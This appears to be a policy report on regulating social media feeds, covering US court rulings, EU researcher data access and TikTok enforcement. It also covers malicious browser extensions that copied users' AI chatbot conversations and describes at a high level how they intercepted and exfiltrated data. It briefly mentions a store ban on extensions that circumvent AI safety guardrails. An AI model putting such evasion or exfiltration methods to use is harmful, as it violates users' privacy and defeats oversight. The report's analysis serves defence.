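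The definition of a recommendation could also be too broad. Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account. That information includes the list of accounts a user follows, so the definition, read literally, also covers a follow-only feed. The minister's rules will need a narrower definition if the two options are to differ.

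The same draft lets the minister require "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how a service's features work for them, including what kind of content it recommends. A more ambitious measure, a choice of outside rankers, might fit that description, but the government has not proposed it. Platforms would surely argue that the power to require new controls does not extend to making them give other companies access.

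Requiring platforms to ask users whether they want a follow-only feed is still better than letting them hide the option in a menu. Many apps already have a "Following" tab but return people to recommendations the next time they open the app. If platforms also had to publish the answers, outsiders would have their first good evidence of how many people prefer a follow-only feed.

Judging by the seven-week experiment on X, switching to a follow-only feed may do little to change what people believe. It may do more for people who want to see their friends' posts or spend less time scrolling.

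Australia's opposition said the law's penalties could push platforms to restrict lawful speech, according to an Associated Press report cited by GeekRadar. That objection applies more to the law's duties about harmful content than to the choice of feed, which removes nothing from the platform.

### What *Moody* decided and left open

An American version of any of these laws must comply with the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as people's. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which technology trade groups challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views expressed.

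The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to a main feed such as Facebook's. When a platform uses its own standards to choose and arrange posts, it is editing a collection of other people's speech, much as a newspaper editor does. A state can't interfere with that collection just because it wants a different balance of views.

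The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the platform's own standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same question about an algorithm that automatically shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

Whether a prediction counts as the platform's speech matters for middleware because most ranking systems rely heavily on prediction. If it does, a law that makes Facebook change its feed restricts what Facebook says; otherwise, a legislature has much more freedom to regulate the feed.

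### The ruling in San Jose

On 5 August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, ruled on separate requests from Meta, Google and TikTok to block part of California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act while their lawsuits continued. That part of the law bars platforms from giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's verified consent.

Meta (2025) had relied directly on *Moody* in its complaint to argue that its "expressive choices" affect every feed of other people's posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Next Web's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* summarizes Davila's view of a personalized feed as closer to a mirror than a message. According to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law* (2026), he found the companies had not shown that their personalized feeds carry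 an expressive message or "reflect human editorial judgment".

Under Davila's decision, *Moody* still protects a company that removes a post for breaking its rules. The decision treats recommending a post differently, at least when the recommendation is based on a prediction of what the user will find engaging. It is preliminary and based on what the companies had shown so far. They appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and later in August Davila refused to block the law during the appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports.

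EPIC (2026), a privacy group that took California's side, argues that companies add features to keep people scrolling whatever the posts are about. On this view, a feed that shows one teenager football and another make-up tutorials, to keep both scrolling, expresses no opinion about either subject. A law against that method doesn't favour any viewpoint, unlike the Texas law in *Moody*, which dealt with the views platforms had to carry.

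Masnick, whose essay on protocols helped inspire the middleware movement, strongly disagrees. In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), he objects that Davila turned a question *Moody* had left open into a rule that recommendations get no protection. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), Calvert adds that the audience's interests are also at stake, because the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful posts they enjoy.

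The critics have a stronger argument from how ranking systems work than from precedent. Davila described the companies as relying on their algorithms' "number-crunching capabilities". That fairly describes the model that predicts reactions, but people at the company use their judgement to choose the weights. Blocking and recommending also overlap, because a platform can hide a post almost completely by giving it a low enough score.

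California could reply that not every human judgement is speech. When a supermarket manager chooses to put the best-selling cereal at eye level, few shoppers would see that as a statement. The same may be true of a ranking weight that treats every reply alike, whatever its subject. A rule that ranks hateful or misleading posts lower, though, is much more like an editor's decision.

Most large platforms probably use both kinds of rule in the same feed, so a single answer is unlikely to be right for the whole feed. A court could instead ask which part of the ranking a law restricts. This would be fairer than treating all recommendations alike, but the court would need evidence about how the ranking works, most of which the company holds.

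### What this means for an American mandate

Utah's act should be easier to defend in court than a law about ranking, because it doesn't tell a company what to put in its feed. The exemption for ranking systems and the 2026 clause on receiving data both help. A duty to accept and display posts from other services would look more like the Texas law, which tried to make platforms carry speech they didn't want. The changes that make Utah's act less useful to an outside ranker may also make it more likely to survive a legal challenge.

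A law requiring Facebook to offer outside rankers alongside its own would let it keep its edited feed but require it to deliver other companies' versions through its app. If higher courts accept Davila's reasoning, a state could defend such a law by arguing that a purely predictive feed is not Facebook's speech. If they reject it, the state would have to show that the extra choice does not interfere with Facebook's own speech.

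Davila's distinction would give platforms an odd incentive to add more of their own values to the ranking, because doing so could strengthen their First Amendment defence. But they could then lose protection under Section 230, as the judges in the Rohingya case suggested.

Outside rankers would face the same trade-off. A service that ranks hostile posts lower or promotes wisdom expresses a view about what people should read, so it would have a good claim to First Amendment protection if a state tried to ban it. A custom feed like Bluesky's For You, which works from users' likes, would have a weaker claim. Techdirt says the California law covers almost any recommendation system with some personalization. On that reading, a hobbyist who runs a custom feed might also need parents' consent before showing it to teenagers.

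## Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms control their rankings but makes them accountable for the risks those rankings create and gives outside researchers a right to data about those risks. These duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

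### Public data and internal data

Article 40 of the act offers researchers two routes. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts. Researchers ask the platform for this data directly. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them to consider this route first. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what the study needs. The platform then has to provide access without undue delay, in real time if technically possible. Researchers at non-profit groups can qualify, so a watchdog like AlgorithmWatch could use this route.

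Public data doesn't show what any particular person saw, but researchers can compare it with volunteers' feeds, as AlgorithmWatch did in its Instagram project. With bulk access to public posts, researchers could include thousands of creators in the comparison instead of a few dozen.

Paragraph 4 gives researchers a right to request internal data. The act has included this right since 2022, but nobody could use it until the detailed rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), came into force on 29 October 2025. Examples in the rules include the posts a platform showed to individual users, the data it used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives different users different versions of a feature and compares what they do. Outsiders in the earlier cases lacked most of this data.

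The conditions are also stricter. Applicants must belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge, so a newsroom like The Markup would probably struggle to qualify. The project must also help people understand a "systemic risk" in the EU or judge what a platform is doing about one. The act's list of risks is broad and includes illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children or mental health. But a researcher who only wanted to know which ranking people enjoy most would have to connect that question to a listed risk.

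### One request from start to finish

Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to study TikTok's "For You" feed. When adults watch a few weight-loss videos to the end, how many more does TikTok then show them, and how much of the increase comes from the weight its ranking system gives to watch time? A browser extension would miss the phone app, where most people use TikTok, and a user's exported history wouldn't include the videos TikTok considered and rejected. Her request would go through four stages:

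1. **Application.** She applies through an online portal for a year of records from 50,000 randomly chosen EU accounts, without names. She wants the videos TikTok showed each account, how long the user watched, any stored scores for candidate videos, and the results of tests that changed the weight on watch time. She has to justify each item and the time period, name her funders, and explain how she will keep the data safe.
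2. **Decision by the coordinator.** Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that helps enforce the act. She can apply to the Dutch one, but it only gives an opinion. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides, because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. It has 80 working days, which it can extend if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request" that sets a deadline and the method of access.
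3. **Objection by the platform.** TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. The Irish regulator rules on this within another 15 days. If TikTok still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, which it has to pay for and which the regulator can decline. It can also go to court.
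4. **Access.** The regulator may require her to work in a secure environment, a computer system where she can analyse the records but not take them away.

The second ground for objecting is most likely to matter in ranking research, since platforms treat scores and weights as trade secrets. The rules give the psychologist some protection, because commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing data, though they can justify stricter conditions, such as a secure environment instead of a download.

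The first ground could be harder to overcome. If TikTok says it deletes the scores of rejected videos within hours, the regulator can ask it for evidence, but neither the regulator nor the psychologist can request data that no longer exists.

Either the platform or a third party can run the secure environment, and the operator must log who enters and provide enough computing power for the study. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* suggests using its own Virtual Compute Environment or Dropbox. The regulator makes the final decision, and it would do better to choose an independent operator for a study that might embarrass TikTok, because a company that runs the environment might be able to follow a critical analysis while the researcher is still working on it. The rules do prevent TikTok from limiting which standard analysis tools the researcher uses, or from making her delete data, unless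 the reasoned request specifies this.

If each stage used its full time limit, including 65 working days to request, start and finish mediation, nearly eight months would pass before the dispute was over, even without a lawsuit. The psychologist's records would be valid evidence of what TikTok did last year, but platforms change their rankings so often that the records might not show what it is doing by the time she publishes. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's outline of the process, adds that she could lose access at any point if she broke the terms it was granted on.

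### The first year of applications

*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. In a keynote on 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that coordinators had still not approved any applications for internal data (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The route had therefore produced no studies after almost a year.

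Goanta and Iamnitchi, two researchers in the Netherlands, have described one refused data request in detail. Their team wanted to know how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over the same election, so the subject clearly fell within the act's scope. The team requested public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably supply, along with internal data such as TikTok's moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported.

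In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for access on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. They had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods, shown that they could keep the data secure, or explained what they would publish. They had also not proved that they worked at a university, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

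Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal request that a platform could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and its data protection and security staff from the start. They also defend the high standard, because the data could reveal some of Europe's most serious weaknesses.

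That is generous but partly right, because a regulator that gave a year of people's viewing records to a careless team could cause another Cambridge Analytica scandal. However, two members of this team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work. If people that well prepared failed on five criteria, the instructions were probably inadequate, and much of the guidance appeared only after they had applied. An email could also have solved the problem of an untranslated employment contract.

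A refused applicant has 14 days to request a review under Irish law, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). Researchers can also fix the problems and reapply, which may be quicker than a review.

Other delays have less to do with applicants. Coimisiún na Meán was the coordinator for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025), so one regulator in a small country handles most of the work. Weller said that coordinators went through several rounds of questions before they would consider approving an application. A researcher who wants to compare TikTok with Instagram has to submit a separate application for each platform.

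Applicants also have to ask for data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may request data that isn't in a catalogue, but in practice they have to guess that it exists and then explain why they need it.

The law doesn't define "data" either. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word to mean anonymous totals in ready-made datasets. The psychologist could do little with totals. If a table showed that TikTok recommended 2% more weight-loss videos in March than in February, she couldn't tell whether a few people received hundreds more or everyone received one more. The Commission's examples include records of what individuals saw, which should help her if TikTok makes this argument.

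### X's fine and the public-data route

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more actively. In July 2024 it preliminarily found that X was denying researchers access to public data. In June 2025 it made the online shop AliExpress's commitments on such access legally binding. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were not giving researchers adequate access either (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

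In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The case covered X's paid blue checkmarks (which the Commission considered deceptive), its archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping, and that X unnecessarily obstructed those who applied for access.

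If the Commission's view is upheld, X cannot use its terms to take away access that European law gives to qualifying researchers. The position is very different in the United States, where X's terms include charges for large-scale scraping. The Commission's view would not protect everyone who scrapes X. It also covers only public posts, so it would not settle whether a volunteer's extension may record a personal feed.

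X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the decision, and in September the US government decided to join X's challenge. A court challenge doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension, so X still has to carry out the plan. The approval came two years after the preliminary finding, and it doesn't prove that researchers are getting data.

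American officials have described the fine as an attack on American companies. The Commission's other cases on researcher access make that claim less convincing, because they include AliExpress and TikTok, which both have Chinese roots. Peers also notes that nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American. However, when the Commission summarized its enforcement on public data in May 2026, X was the only company it listed as fined.

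If the court upholds the part of the decision about researchers, platforms other than X will also find it much harder to prohibit scraping in their terms. If it annuls that part, researchers may have to rely on whatever access each platform chooses to offer. Weller says platforms already disagree about which data counts as public and handle applications very differently.

### TikTok and the power to order a change

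Researchers with access can show that a ranking system causes harm, but they cannot make a platform change it, as the Commission can. The act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It allows the Commission to demand internal data, investigate, and fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission used these powers against TikTok's For You feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects to a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. According to the fuller press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok treats repeated watching or liking as a sign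 of interest even when the videos are about weight loss or body image. The Commission thinks TikTok did not assess this risk properly or do enough to reduce it.

The Commission's findings on TikTok's feed are preliminary, and TikTok does not yet have to change anything. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can answer the Commission's case or offer binding commitments, as AliExpress did. The Commission could impose a fine only in a final decision. Some headlines made the findings sound like an order, such as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, also reports that Brussels is demanding fundamental changes.

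In its announcement, the Commission describes how the feed works and why it could be harmful, but cites no study, dataset or outside researcher as evidence. Published research may well have influenced the investigators. Vetted researcher access was also supposed to inform actions like this one, the Commission's strongest so far against a ranking system, but internal data obtained that way almost certainly played no part, because no one had received any by mid-September.

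Nearly every personalized feed recommends more of what people watch, so this alone doesn't show that TikTok's feed is unusually harmful. The Commission doesn't have to prove unusual harm, because it alleges that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk. But measuring how large the effect is, or finding out which users it harms most, requires a study like the psychologist's.

Her study would be just as useful after a final decision. If TikTok responded by adding a button to reset the feed, the button might do very little, as Mozilla's experiment showed with YouTube's buttons. Someone, preferably independent of TikTok, would have to compare the videos people received before and after using it.

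### What access adds and what it leaves to the platform

If coordinators start approving requests, researchers will be able to answer questions that they cannot answer with extensions or donated records. They could include phone users and draw a random sample from all accounts, which would avoid self-selection bias. They could also study months before the research was planned. If the platform has kept the scores of its candidate posts, they could identify which posts it considered but never sent to users.

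A/B tests may be the most valuable item on the Commission's list. Stray's experiment, though large, could not distinguish between its five rankers. A platform may already have run randomized comparisons of similar rankings on millions of users' phones. Vetted researchers could request those results without persuading anyone to install software.

However, researchers can request only the results of tests the platform chose to run. If TikTok has never tried giving less weight to watch time on weight-loss videos, it has no results to share, and Article 40 doesn't let the psychologist make TikTok run the test. On a website, she could test a new ranking herself with an extension like Piccardi's, without needing approval from the company or a regulator.

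She would also depend on TikTok to extract the right records and describe them accurately. The company must supply documentation, such as a codebook explaining what each field means, but an honest mistake in the extraction could be very hard to detect from inside a secure environment. When ads went missing from Facebook's Ad Library in 2019, people noticed because the library was public, whereas only a few researchers would see the psychologist's dataset.

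The psychologist can check TikTok's records against donated data. Suppose 200 volunteers record their TikTok screens for a week and let her find their accounts in its records. If the recordings contain 100,000 videos and TikTok's log for the same accounts lists 99,900 of them, she can be fairly confident in the rest of the log. If it lists only 80,000, she should find out what is missing before she publishes. The volunteers don't need to represent all of TikTok's users for this test, because she is comparing two records of the same screens.

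## Extensions that stole users' AI conversations

Checking a platform's records against what volunteers see requires software that monitors their screens, and people have good reason to hesitate before installing it. Between July 2025 and June 2026, several ordinary-looking browser extensions copied their users' conversations with ChatGPT and other AI assistants. These extensions worked much like the ones researchers use to study and reorder feeds.

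### Three incidents

Urban VPN Proxy is a free extension that hides a user's internet address from websites. By December 2025 it had more than 6 million users on Chrome, a rating of 4.7 out of 5, and a "Featured" badge, which Google gave only to extensions its staff had reviewed. That month Koi Security, a company that sells tools for detecting dangerous extensions, reported that Urban VPN had been collecting AI conversations since an update on 9 July. The extension copied every prompt and reply on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants, even when the VPN was off. Users could stop the copying only by uninstalling the extension.

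Koi found the same code in three sister products, including an ad blocker. The four extensions together had about 8 million users on Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Some of those users probably never used an AI assistant in their browser, so fewer than 8 million likely had conversations stolen.

The publisher had disclosed part of this. The extension's setup screen listed "ChatAI communication" among the data it processed to protect users, and the privacy policy said that the publisher passed on AI prompts for marketing analytics. An affiliated data broker, BIScience, received the raw browsing data. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes such collection as "technically disclosed" but far outside what users expect. Even "technically disclosed" overstates what people who had installed the extension before July were told, because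 they received the new code automatically and never saw the new setup screen.

All four extensions had disappeared from the Chrome store by 18 December and from the Edge store by 23 December, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). Koi could not tell whether Google had removed them from its store or the publisher had withdrawn them. Urban VPN later returned to the Chrome Web Store, where its page, *Urban VPN Proxy*, lists a version dated 12 February 2026. According to the page, some features send the publisher a record of the sites a user visits, but the page doesn't mention AI conversations. G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) confirmed Koi's findings in an older version of Urban VPN, so the extension's return does not prove that it resumed collecting AI conversations.

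Two fake AI sidebars took users' conversations without any real disclosure. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* identifies them as copies of an extension from the company AITOPIA for chatting with AI models beside any web page. One copy had 600,000 users and a Featured badge, and the other had 300,000 users. Both asked to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", but every 30 minutes they sent their operators complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the address of every open tab. When a user uninstalled one, it opened a tab offering the other.

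OX reported the sidebars to Google on 29 December 2025. The badge was removed first, as The Hacker News (2026) noted, and SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later reported that both sidebars were no longer in the store. By then they were widely used at work, and Microsoft detected activity from them in the business accounts of more than 20,000 organizations.

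On 13 June 2026, researchers at MalExt Sentry, which tracks malicious extensions, exposed a scheme they named PromptSnatcher. It involved two ad blockers, Smart Adblocker, with about 80,000 users, and Adblock for Browser, with about 10,000. Both did block ads. According to Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), the extensions also recorded conversations on eight AI services, storing up to 10,000 characters of a prompt and 30,000 of a reply, and noted whether the user had a paid subscription. Users had agreed only to "Enhanced Protection", and the Firefox versions declared that they collected no data.

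MalExt Sentry's researchers filed abuse reports with the Chrome store, according to their post in OffSeq's *PromptSnatcher*. Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats*, published more than two weeks after the discovery, advised people to remove the extensions themselves and did not mention any action by Google.

Some well-known companies collect AI conversations more openly. The security firm Secure Annex found that an extension from Similarweb, which sells web traffic statistics, was collecting them from its 1 million users. The Hacker News reports that the monitoring began in May 2025 and that Similarweb added a pop-up explaining it on 1 January 2026. With the pop-up, Similarweb is more honest than the PromptSnatcher operators, but both had the same access to what their users typed.

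### Why one permission serves both purposes

When someone installs an extension, the browser asks whether the extension may read and change pages on certain websites or on all of them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that ad blockers and password managers have the same permissions as hostile extensions. An ad blocker has to read a page to find the ads, and a reranker has to read posts to sort them.

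Urban VPN replaced the functions that a web page uses to fetch data, so that every message passed through the extension's code first. Piccardi's reranking extension did the same on X. Both extensions read private data inside the page and sent it to a remote server. Those steps alone don't show whether the server belongs to a university or a data broker, or what its owner will do with the data.

A permission that let an extension reorder a page but not send data out would suit a reranker that runs entirely on the user's computer. It would be hard to enforce, though, because an extension that can change a page can add an image whose web address contains the stolen text. When the browser fetches the image, it sends the text with the request.

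### Updates and new owners

Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically by default. This gets security fixes to users quickly, and research extensions may need these updates to keep working when a platform changes its data format. It also means that users who trust an extension are trusting all its future versions.

Chrome asks users for consent again if an update needs more powerful permissions. Someone who plans to add malicious code later can avoid this second prompt by requesting broad permissions at the start. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes a fake login-code generator that asked for access to every website, although none of its code used that access. DomainTools thinks the operators were probably saving the access for a malicious update.

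The PromptSnatcher operators could reach new targets without updating their extensions, which fetched a list of AI services from a remote server. Meta AI was on that list but not in the extensions' own code. An extension called Chat AI, with more than 70,000 users and a Featured badge, displays a web page from its publisher's server. G DATA did not show that Chat AI steals conversations, but the publisher can change that page at any time.

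Selling an extension can be as dangerous as a bad update, because the buyer gets its users, ratings and permissions. In 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about 2 million users that saved memory by putting unused tabs to sleep, sold it to an unidentified buyer. Google disabled it as malware in February 2021.

Research extensions face this risk mainly after a study ends, when nobody is maintaining them but thousands of people may still have them installed. A buyer or a hacker who took over the developer's account could send all those people new code. Researchers can prevent this by making the extension uninstall itself, as those running the 2022 YouTube study mentioned earlier promised to do.

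### What Cambridge Analytica shows

Platforms that refuse to open their data to outsiders often cite Cambridge Analytica. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered people a personality quiz through a Facebook app, and about 270,000 installed it. Facebook's API then let apps collect data about a user's friends too, so the app gathered data on up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who had agreed. Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

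Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 and accepted written assurances that the companies had deleted the data. The transfer became a public scandal in March 2018, when a former Cambridge Analytica employee told newspapers what had happened.

The case supports some of the platforms' caution. Kogan was an academic at a respected university, so credentials are not enough to show that a researcher can be trusted with data. His users could not consent on behalf of their friends, and Facebook could not be sure of getting the data back once it had left. These points apply to any archive of volunteers' feeds, including the one Stray's team built. If somebody leaked or sold such an archive, it would expose the volunteers' friends without their consent, much like the 87 million people in Kogan's case.

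The case is much weaker evidence against audited tools. Facebook's own API supplied the friends' data under rules Facebook had written, and no independent reviewer had checked what the app collected or where the data went. The Ad Observer extension, which Facebook tried to stop partly on privacy grounds, collected ads, so its developers could have passed only ads to a political consultancy. Its code was public, and Mozilla had reviewed it.

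Platforms now have better examples than Cambridge Analytica when they warn people about extensions. But a ban in a platform's terms mostly stops people and organizations that identify themselves and answer legal letters, such as AlgorithmWatch. Urban VPN's publisher did not need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to copy conversations.

Platforms' one good reply is that if installing research extensions became normal, criminals would probably imitate them, as they imitated AITOPIA's sidebar. Volunteers might struggle to tell a real university extension from a copy with a similar name and logo. That is a reason to give people a reliable way to identify approved tools, which platforms could help provide.

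### Safeguards for research extensions

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one website | Copying from other sites | Everything on that site, possibly including private messages |
| Processing on the user's device | Leaks from the researchers' servers | Anything the code still sends, now or after an update |
| Open code | Hidden collection, if somebody looks | A store version that differs from the published code |
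| Outside security review | Dangerous code in the version reviewed | Later versions and the researchers' servers |
| Ethics board | Vague consent and needless collection | Software faults, and companies that answer to no board |
| Accreditation | Anonymous or unaccountable operators | The accreditor's mistakes, and fakes of approved tools |

Narrow access suits research extensions better than most popular ones. An ad blocker has to work on every site, but a reranker for X needs permission only for X, and with that permission it could not have read anyone's ChatGPT conversations. Researchers can promise not to collect direct messages, as Piccardi and colleagues suggest. But if the extension has permission for all of X, keeping that promise depends on its code, which an update could change.

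Keeping the data on the participant's computer would remove much of the remaining risk, and a small model there could handle simple jobs such as recognizing political posts. Studies that need a large language model still have to send posts to a server, and often on to an AI company. Researchers must therefore weigh more accurate scores against the privacy of everyone whose posts are in the feed.

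Anyone can inspect a Chrome extension's code, and the store has banned deliberately unreadable code since October 2018, according to the Chromium Blog (2018). Even so, Koi's report came more than five months after Urban VPN's July update. Koi found the data collection with an automated tool that scanned for extensions able to read AI conversations, and an automated scanner also led MalExt Sentry to PromptSnatcher. Publishing code helps mainly when someone has the time or software to check it, and a small university project's code may go unchecked.

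Google's review did not stop Urban VPN or the fake sidebar with the badge. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), a study of the Chrome store, found that rule-breaking extensions could stay available for months or years, and that 86% of them closely resembled extensions the store had already vetted. Outside security experts would probably review a single research tool more thoroughly, but their review would be out of date after the tool's next update.

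Reviewing every update would fix that but would disrupt some experiments. If X changes its data format, a reranking study may lose a week of data while its update waits for approval. A reasonable compromise would let routine repairs through quickly and require a new review whenever an update changes which pages the extension reads, what it collects or where it sends the data.

Ethics boards examine questions that a code review misses, such as whether a study needs friends' names. In 2015 a Cambridge University ethics panel rejected Kogan's proposal to use data from Facebook users and their friends in academic research. But his company had already collected such data and needed no approval from the university.

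An accreditation scheme could combine these checks and hold a named institution responsible for each tool. It would also need the power to suspend a tool quickly. The Featured badge was a simple form of accreditation, and it made things worse for Urban VPN's users by giving them a reason to trust the extension. Hogg and colleagues suggest strict control over the few services that handle sensitive data. That would suit research extensions, which are few enough for an accreditor to examine properly. But approval can also be too slow, as researchers seeking platforms' internal data in Europe have found.

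### The power of browser makers and stores

Outside researchers can make an extension without Facebook's permission, but they usually need Google's to distribute it. Most volunteers will install extensions only from an official store, and Google runs both Chrome and its store. Google can remove an extension from the store, disable copies people have already installed, or change what all extensions can do.

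The biggest recent change is Manifest V3, a set of rules for what Chrome extensions can do and how developers build them. According to Google's *Manifest V3*, an extension can run only code included in the package that the store reviews. Most extensions also can no longer pause any network request and decide whether to let it through. Instead, they have to use a more limited system in which they give the browser a set of rules and the browser does the blocking. Google says the changes improve privacy, security and performance.

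In July 2025, Chrome disabled extensions built under its previous rules, Manifest V2. Google's extension store removed the last of them on 31 August 2026, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. CyberInsider points out that the removal also affected people using other browsers that still supported the old extensions, because many of them relied on Google's store. Microsoft (2026) plans to retire Manifest V2 in Edge by early 2027.

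The rules did not stop the thefts. Urban VPN kept collecting conversations for months after Chrome had disabled Manifest V2, and PromptSnatcher came to light almost a year after that. Both intercepted data inside the web page, a method that doesn't depend on the ability Google removed. The ban on remote code blocks one dangerous technique, but Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* says the ban doesn't cover data. An extension can therefore still download a list of new sites to watch.

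Research rerankers also intercept feeds inside the page, so they can work under Manifest V3. The new rules restrict ad blockers more. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* reports that the change ended Chrome support for uBlock Origin, one of the most popular ad blockers. Its developer offers a less capable version that complies with Manifest V3.

Google earns most of its money from advertising, and its rules weakened ad blockers, which reduce that income. Its security reasons may still be sincere, since an extension that can intercept every web request can also spy on the user. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more.

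Google has a similar conflict of interest over ranking, because it also owns YouTube and the world's largest search engine. A researcher who wants to rerank YouTube's recommendations for Chrome users has to distribute the tool through Google's store. It is reassuring that Google let Mozilla offer RegretsReporter there even though Mozilla used it to criticize YouTube, but the decision was Google's.

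Google tightened its store rules again in 2026. From 1 August, extensions may collect only the data strictly necessary for their single stated purpose (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Developers must also disclose all data collection prominently and tell existing users if their practices change. If Google had enforced these rules a year earlier, Urban VPN's publisher could not have relied on a privacy policy that few people read. The new rules will probably not stop developers from lying about what they collect.

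The single-purpose rule could cause trouble for honest researchers. A strict reviewer might decide that Zuckerman's Unfollow Everything 2.0 can empty a feed without collecting data for its optional study, and tell him to remove the study or publish it as a separate extension.

A separate extension may be harder to publish too. In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (2026) says publishers now start with a limit of two extensions, though they can ask for more. Bay also announced that Google would end the Featured badge later in 2026 and encourage people to rely on ratings, with more weight on recent reviews. Ratings would not have helped in these cases, because users rate the features they can see. Urban VPN scored 4.7, and one of the fake sidebars scored 4.6.

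Walton also announced a ban on extensions that get around the safety guardrails or "usage restrictions" of AI services. Google could use the ban against tools that help people misuse a chatbot. But if a chatbot's terms prohibit automated collection of its answers, Google could also use the ban against extensions that audit those answers. Google would be making that decision while running its own chatbot, Gemini. Researchers would be better protected if an independent body could hear appeals when a store removes a tool that studies the store owner's products.

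## Whether these methods carry over to AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also determine what people see, and outsiders have begun to study and change them with methods like those used on feeds. But assistants give users an answer instead of a list of posts, which makes some methods easier to use and others nearly useless.

### What an assistant ranks

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. An assistant that can search the web typically works like this:

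1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the software passes some of them to the model.
3. The model writes an answer from those pages and from what it learned in training, usually with links to a few sources.
4. The company may show advertising with the answer.

The search engine ranks the pages, the software discards most of them, and the model selects which three hotels to name and which to list first. If people treat hotels the way Chan's participants treated Reddit posts, the first hotel listed has an advantage that few users will notice.

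In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Outsiders will want to know whether a hotel that pays for an ad is also treated more favorably in the answer beside it.

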